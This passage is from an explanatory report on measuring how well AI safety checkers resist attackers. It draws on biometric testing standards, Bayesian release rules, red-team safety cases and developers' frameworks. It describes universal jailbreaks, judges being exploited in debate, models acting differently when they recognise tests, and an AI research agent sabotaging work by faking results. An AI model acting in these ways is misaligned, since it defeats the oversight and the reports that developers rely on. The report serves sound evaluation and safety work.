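| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 0 | 0 |
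| Total | | 12 | 0 |

A total of up to 9 means an attacker with "basic" potential could carry out the attack. Scores of 10 to 13 require "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". If the expert's jailbreak were the easiest attack on the guard, the guard would resist basic attackers but not enhanced-basic ones, and after publication it would no longer resist basic attackers either.

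These levels define an attacker class in terms that a developer can check. Saying that a guard resists attackers of moderate potential is much more precise than saying that it is secure. But the score isn't a probability, and it depends on evaluators finding the easiest attack. If they miss it, the product is rated too highly.

AI tools also make the points harder to assign. An uncensored model that writes jailbreaks can give a beginner some of an expert's skill, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it. An old attack's score would therefore change as AI tools improved, as it would on Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks.

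### Casual impostors and prepared fakes

A fingerprint or face scanner is a checker that decides whether somebody is the registered user. It can wrongly accept a stranger whose own finger or face happens to match, or an attacker who uses a fake, such as a silicone fingerprint or a mask. Biometric testers measure these two error rates separately, because a scanner that accepts one stranger in 10,000 might accept a good fake one time in five.

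Testing for casual impostors takes fairly little effort, since testers can compare every person's recording with everyone else's. Recordings from 245 people give 29,890 pairs, close to the 30,000 comparisons without a false match needed under the rule of three for a limit of one in 10,000. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. Testers can't multiply tests of fakes this way, because somebody has to make each fake and present it to the scanner.

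The international standard for testing fakes, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (second edition, 2023), also uses the word "species". It means a set of fakes made by the same method but copying different people, such as printed photographs of faces. For each species, testers calculate the share of fakes that the detector wrongly classifies as genuine. The detector's result at a given level of attack potential is the highest rate for any species, not the average. The standard also has a measure for the whole system, because a fake that gets past the detector may still fail to match the registered user.

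The difference between the worst rate and the average can be large. If a scanner blocks 13 species completely but accepts the fourteenth 70% of the time, the average acceptance rate is 5%. An attacker who knows which species works will succeed 70% of the time.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and report but doesn't set a passing score. Certification programmes and governments do that. When the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, began certifying biometric systems in 2018, it required

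- a false-acceptance rate below one in 10,000 for casual impostors,
- a false-rejection rate below 3% for genuine users, and
- an acceptance rate below 20% for each of 14 species of fake, six of them simple and eight requiring more time and skill.

FIDO has since revised its rules. US government guidelines from 2017 also set a limit for each type of attack, recommending that a system block at least 90% of each relevant type.

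FIDO applied its first two limits to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, which is less demanding than the usual 95%. With no errors, a one-sided 80% bound of one in 10,000 requires about 16,000 independent comparisons, instead of the 30,000 required at 95%.

A separate limit for each species also requires enough tests of each one. If a laboratory presents one species of fake 150 times and the scanner rejects them all, the 95% upper bound on that species' acceptance rate is about 2%. For 95% confidence about all 14 species at once, the bound for each rises to about 3.7%. Pooling all 2,100 attempts would give a bound of 0.14%, but only for an attacker who chose among the species as evenly as the laboratory did.

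### What carries over to AI checkers

AI developers could adopt much of this reporting system. They could publish one false-acceptance rate for ordinary mistakes and another for deliberate attacks, as biometric testers do for strangers and fakes. They could also group attacks by the skill and access they require, test each kind enough times to get a useful bound on its success rate, and report the worst result at each level. If a guard has several layers, they could test each classifier separately as well as the complete system, since an attack that passes one layer may fail at the next.

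The biometric limits are harder to apply to AI checkers. A phone can lock after a few failed attempts, and an attacker usually needs a separate fake for each victim. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on many questions and share it with thousands of people. A 20% acceptance rate might be tolerable for a phone that allows five tries, although an attacker would still succeed about 67% of the time if the tries were independent. An AI checker with the same rate would offer almost no protection if it allowed unlimited tries.

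A list of attack species also goes out of date much faster for language models. Biometric laboratories mostly work with a limited range of materials and methods, but almost any change in wording, language or format might create a new kind of attack on an AI checker. Even biometric lists can miss a whole category of attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only fakes presented to a sensor, so a scanner could reject every fake in the test and still accept a fake video that an attacker feeds directly into the software, bypassing the camera.

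## When the estimates justify a claim about deployment

After testing a checker, a developer has to decide what the results justify claiming and whether to release it. The developer can easily support the claim that a red team found no way to fool the checker, but that finding may reveal little about real attackers. A claim that harm will stay low depends on many more premises, most of which can't be established by tests alone.

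### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| This search found no false acceptances | The testers scored the outputs correctly and reported every success |
| The checker accepts at most a stated share of the wrong outputs from this source | The developer drew a large enough random sample in advance, and the source will be the same in use |
| Attackers in a stated class won't fool the checker within a stated amount of effort | The search would probably have found any flaw that these attackers could find, and the testers attacked the released version with at least as much access |
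| Harm in deployment will stay below a stated level | How many people will attack, how long they will persist, how much harm a success would do, and how quickly the developer would notice and respond |

Anthropic's first bounty, for example, showed that its participants had found no universal jailbreak, but not that nobody else could.

A soundness proof can show that a checker resists every attacker, without any search. A developer can sometimes show that harm will stay low even if attackers can fool the checker, because each mistake is minor and easy to reverse.

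### How much evidence a release decision needs

Suppose a checker is either unsafe or acceptable. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe checker divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the developer thinks after testing that the checker is unsafe with probability *P*, then releasing it has an expected cost of *PL*, in units of one needless delay, and delaying has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. Releasing is no more costly than delaying when

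*P*/(1 − *P*) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left side is the odds that the checker is unsafe after testing. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before testing, *O*, multiplied by Λ, the likelihood ratio of the test results. The developer should therefore release the checker when

Λ ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*).

Kaur derives this rule for tests of AI models and gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which leaves at most about a 1% chance that the system is unsafe.

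If a search never raises a false alarm, each independent null campaign multiplies the odds by one minus its detection power. Testers can estimate detection power by planting flaws. At a detection power of 0.9, two null campaigns multiply the odds by 0.1² = 0.01, just enough to justify release. At 0.72, three campaigns give 0.022 and four give 0.006, so the regulator needs four. The table shows how many null campaigns a developer needs, starting from even odds.

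| Cost of a missed flaw, in needless delays (*L*) | Power 0.90 | Power 0.72 | Power 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 | 21 |

False alarms can raise these numbers. If the search also reports a serious flaw in 10% of acceptable checkers, two null campaigns at a power of 0.9 give a ratio of 0.012, so the regulator needs a third null campaign.

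A fixed set of prompts can meet the same standard for common failures but not for rare ones. Kaur calculates that reaching a ratio of 0.01 takes 915 prompts without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

The answer also depends on the starting odds. With *L* = 100 and a detection power of 0.72, a developer who initially estimates a 10% chance of a serious flaw needs two null campaigns, while one who estimates a 90% chance needs six. A developer who wants to release a product could therefore wait for the results and then choose values of *O* and *L* that justify release. Kaur recommends publishing the decision criteria before testing and reporting both values with the result.

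A developer can also reduce *L* by giving only trusted customers access at first, since a missed flaw would then probably do less harm. Sometimes a developer may decide that a delay is worthwhile. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

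### When every campaign misses the same flaw

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the campaigns are independent. Suppose 5% of the serious flaws that a checker might have are impossible for any of the campaigns to find, and each campaign has a 90% chance of finding any other flaw. If testers plant only flaws that the campaigns can find, they will measure a detection power of 0.9 and conclude that two null campaigns are enough. But the correct likelihood ratio after *n* null campaigns is

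0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^*n*.

This is about 0.06 after two campaigns, and it never falls below 0.05. With *L* = 100 and even starting odds, releasing the checker after two null campaigns has about six times the expected loss of delaying. After 100, it still has five times the expected loss. To justify release, the developer would need a different kind of search, a lower *L* or a good reason to think such flaws are less common.

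*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that Google DeepMind keep its red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may try much harder than the red team does.

AI systems that recognise tests could create another shared blind spot. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever its situation looks like a test, all the tests together can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does. For example, an AI judge might be stricter during tests, or an AI attacker might use weaker attacks in every campaign. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which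 makes testing before release less reliable.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Developers often combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers it considers are novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

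Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attack. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many each person succeeds with and how long it takes. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves red-teamers' accounts open and adds the time that a real attacker would lose to each ban. It estimates this time by having a separate team try to get around the identity checks.

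A model then converts this effort into expected harm. If novices make *a* serious attempts a year and each success causes damage *D* on average, the expected yearly damage is

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) describes how long novices persist and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The guard doesn't change how many answers an attacker needs, but it makes each one take longer to get. The harm due to the assistant is the expected damage with it minus the expected damage without it.

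Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that requires 100 answers, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. Without a guard, getting the answers takes 20 days and half of the novices persist, so there are 0.5 successful attacks a year. If getting past the guard takes another two days per answer, the total rises to 220 days. If only 2% of novices persist that long, there are 0.02 successful attacks a year. If 0.01 attacks a year would succeed without any assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.01 successful attacks a year.

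A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy would bring the number most of the way back to 0.5. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to keep testing after release, using red-teamers who have months to work and also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is going to cross the threshold, the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

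The table lists the main premises and shows which ones depend on testers standing in for real attackers.

| Premise | Evidence | Does it depend on stand-in attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Novices using one known route to harm are the only serious risk | Experts' judgement of capability tests | No |
| The test requests resemble those that attackers would make | Experts' judgement | Partly, since experts have to imagine attackers' plans |
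| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones | Comparison of the two versions | No |
| Red-teamers are more competent than novices on average, with enough resources and motivation | Hiring, pay and access | Yes |
| The assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use | Arguments that it has little ability or reason to fake good behaviour | No |
| Bans cost attackers at least as much time as the developer estimates | A separate red team and experts' judgement | Yes |
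| The harm model doesn't understate the risk | Experts' estimates | Partly, since experts have to guess how long attackers persist |
| The developer will notice growing risk and respond in time | Continued red-teaming and company policy | Yes |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company policy | No |

The premise about competence compares average individuals, but a popular assistant has many attackers, and the most successful one may share a jailbreak with the rest. The safety case therefore relies heavily on the developer noticing when this happens. In the example simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears. If the developer needs a month to respond, it has two months to discover the jailbreak. Someone who sells access to a jailbreak, as the hacker known as Trim did, may be able to keep the method secret for longer.

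Clymer and colleagues call their harm model a toy and warn that its inputs are very uncertain. The model also works poorly when attackers can cause serious harm quickly or with only a few answers. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

Developers can at least compare one stand-in for real attackers with another. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to match or beat all the bounty participants combined, and in October it announced that it had met this goal. This is useful evidence about the automated attacker's strength, but the bounty participants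 are themselves only stand-ins for people who want to build weapons.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debates in which one AI argues for an answer and another assigns probabilities to its claims. Because human judgements are expensive, an AI imitates a human judge. The safety case makes four claims:

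1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. Near this equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small, stated share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising much.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The theory behind the equilibrium claim considers opponents that play nearly as well as possible, but the company has only the opponents it managed to train. Their rewards might level off because they are near the equilibrium, or because they are avoiding strategies that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing strategies that would earn much more reward.

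One suggestion from Buhl and colleagues is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that reward probably didn't depend on the opponent holding back. But this test is itself a search by a trained attacker, so it could fail for the same reasons as the original training. They don't know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

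The claim about wrong answers holds only if the judge has no serious systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit a bias that affects every debate. A dishonest debater might also make an argument whose flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. The debate method in the paper is designed to make such arguments a losing strategy, but it assumes that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer.

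During deployment, the company runs debates about the agent's actions and retrains the agent on the results. It also runs several debates about each finished research paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. As with repeated calls to an AI judge, running several debates adds much less protection if they make the same mistakes.

To limit the damage from remaining errors, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and the company then resets the system. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take several bad actions, so a low error rate might make it very unlikely. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten of them. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million. If instead one run in 100 contains 100 bad actions and the rest contain none,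 the average error rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of sabotage in a run is 1%. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on their average rate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also fails when a single error could be catastrophic, because an agent with a low error rate could still make that error, and retraining it afterward would be too late.

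### An objection from safety engineering

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term but leave out much of the method. In their view, developers writing AI safety cases mostly argue that a system is safe because they can't find problems with it when they are ready to release it. Aircraft engineers need more than crash-free tests to call a plane safe. They identify possible dangers early, design the plane to remove or reduce them, and keep checking until it leaves service.

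The two AI safety cases partly address this objection. Clymer and colleagues require testing and repairs throughout deployment, and Buhl and colleagues base their argument on how the company trains the agent. But neither covers a system's full history, including whether developers could have left dangerous information out of its training data.

Careful development can't replace adversarial testing either, because nobody understands large neural networks well enough to predict all their failures from their design. In the decision rule, evidence about design affects the starting odds, while test results affect the likelihood ratio. If good design reduces the initial chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 10%, and a missed flaw is 100 times as bad as a delay, the highest likelihood ratio acceptable for release rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The developer then needs much less testing, but only if it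 has good grounds for the 10%.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to justify a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Someone still has to judge how strong that evidence is. In their basic example for weapons of mass destruction, Feakins and colleagues add one safeguard after another but don't estimate how often an attacker could get past them.

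British safety regulation also requires developers who meet a fixed threshold to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of any further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under this principle, a developer whose checker already meets the release rule should still make a cheap repair that would noticeably reduce the risk.

### Cheap errors and catastrophic ones

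Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes when the most harm one decision could do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose a wrong software patch costs a company at most $1,000 and engineers correct the system after every 50 patches. The company can then lose at most $50,000 before a correction. If the system is worth much more than that, the company could reasonably use an imperfect checker and watch its average error rate.

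This works only if the company notices the errors. A patch that causes a crash is easy to spot and reverse, but one that creates a hidden security hole may do far more damage before anyone finds it.

When one false acceptance could be catastrophic, a low average rate may not be low enough. Suppose a developer expects a million attempts on a guard and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. The average success rate would have to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with random tests would take about 300 million independent attempts without a success.

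Instead of trying to demonstrate such a low rate, the developer could try to ensure that a single false acceptance can't cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues' case depends on this, since their attackers need many answers over at least two weeks. If one answer were enough, the developer would need a proof that covers the actual danger, much tighter limits on who can use the system, or a decision not to release it.

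### When an estimate expires

An estimate can stop being valid even if the original test was excellent. The table shows changes that should make a developer test again.

| Change | Why the old estimate may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new model writes the outputs | Its mistakes may be harder to detect |
| Attackers get a stronger model | They may find flaws that the old attacker missed |
| The developer edits the checker | Repairs can create new flaws as well as remove old ones |
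| The checker's code leaks | Attackers have more access than the testers assumed |

A stronger attacker or a code leak can't make a checker sounder, so the rate at which an attacker has already fooled it remains a lower bound on its soundness error. But either change can invalidate an upper bound. Editing the checker can invalidate both bounds, because the edit may block the old attack and introduce a new weakness.

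After an edit, the developer should therefore repeat the successful attacks and run a new search. If the developer has changed a small part of a conventional program, some earlier evidence may still apply. This is harder to argue after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change its response to almost any input.

An estimate should also have an expiry date, because attackers can get better tools even if the developer changes nothing. Clymer and colleagues forecast risk only a month ahead for this reason. xAI (2026) promises to fully reassess its advanced models at least once a year. It also lists events that may lead to smaller evaluations between reassessments, such as a model update, a serious incident or a riskier use. A new attack tool could count as a change in the basis for accepting the risk, but the company would have to notice the tool.

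### What current frameworks require

Many leading developers publish frameworks for how they will manage severe risks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. The frameworks vary in detail, and Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management is still voluntary.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't significantly increase the chance of catastrophic harm. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The policy doesn't set a maximum rate at which attackers may get past these guards. Matching the first classifiers also doesn't guarantee a fixed level of protection,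 because equally strong guards can become less effective as attackers improve.

Claim headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". These are hard to use in the decision rule because some readers would call both a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a flaw "very unlikely". If a missed flaw is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the developer should wait when the chance is 1% but can justify release when it is 0.01%.

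Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. The policy also calls for a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. That review doesn't assess outcomes, so a company could pass even if its guards were easy to fool.

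Outside reviewers can still challenge a developer's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review concerned automated research, but similar access would let outsiders examine the evidence for a checker.

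xAI (2025) did set a number. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, but as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the company didn't say whether this included attempts to jailbreak them. Without an attacker class, the limit is almost meaningless. A model that answered 4% of attempts would pass, yet someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of at least one answer. The section on accepting risk in xAI's 2026 framework requires a safety margin but gives no number.

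According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The two state laws require large developers to publish frameworks, but neither sets a maximum false-acceptance rate for a checker. METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, with sections on whether a risk is acceptable and how well the safeguards work.

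A numerical limit would be useful only if developers also had to report the attackers it covers, the unit of measurement and the detection power of the search. Kaur's reporting template includes most of this information, along with the prior odds and the relative harm of a missed flaw. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were related to one another.
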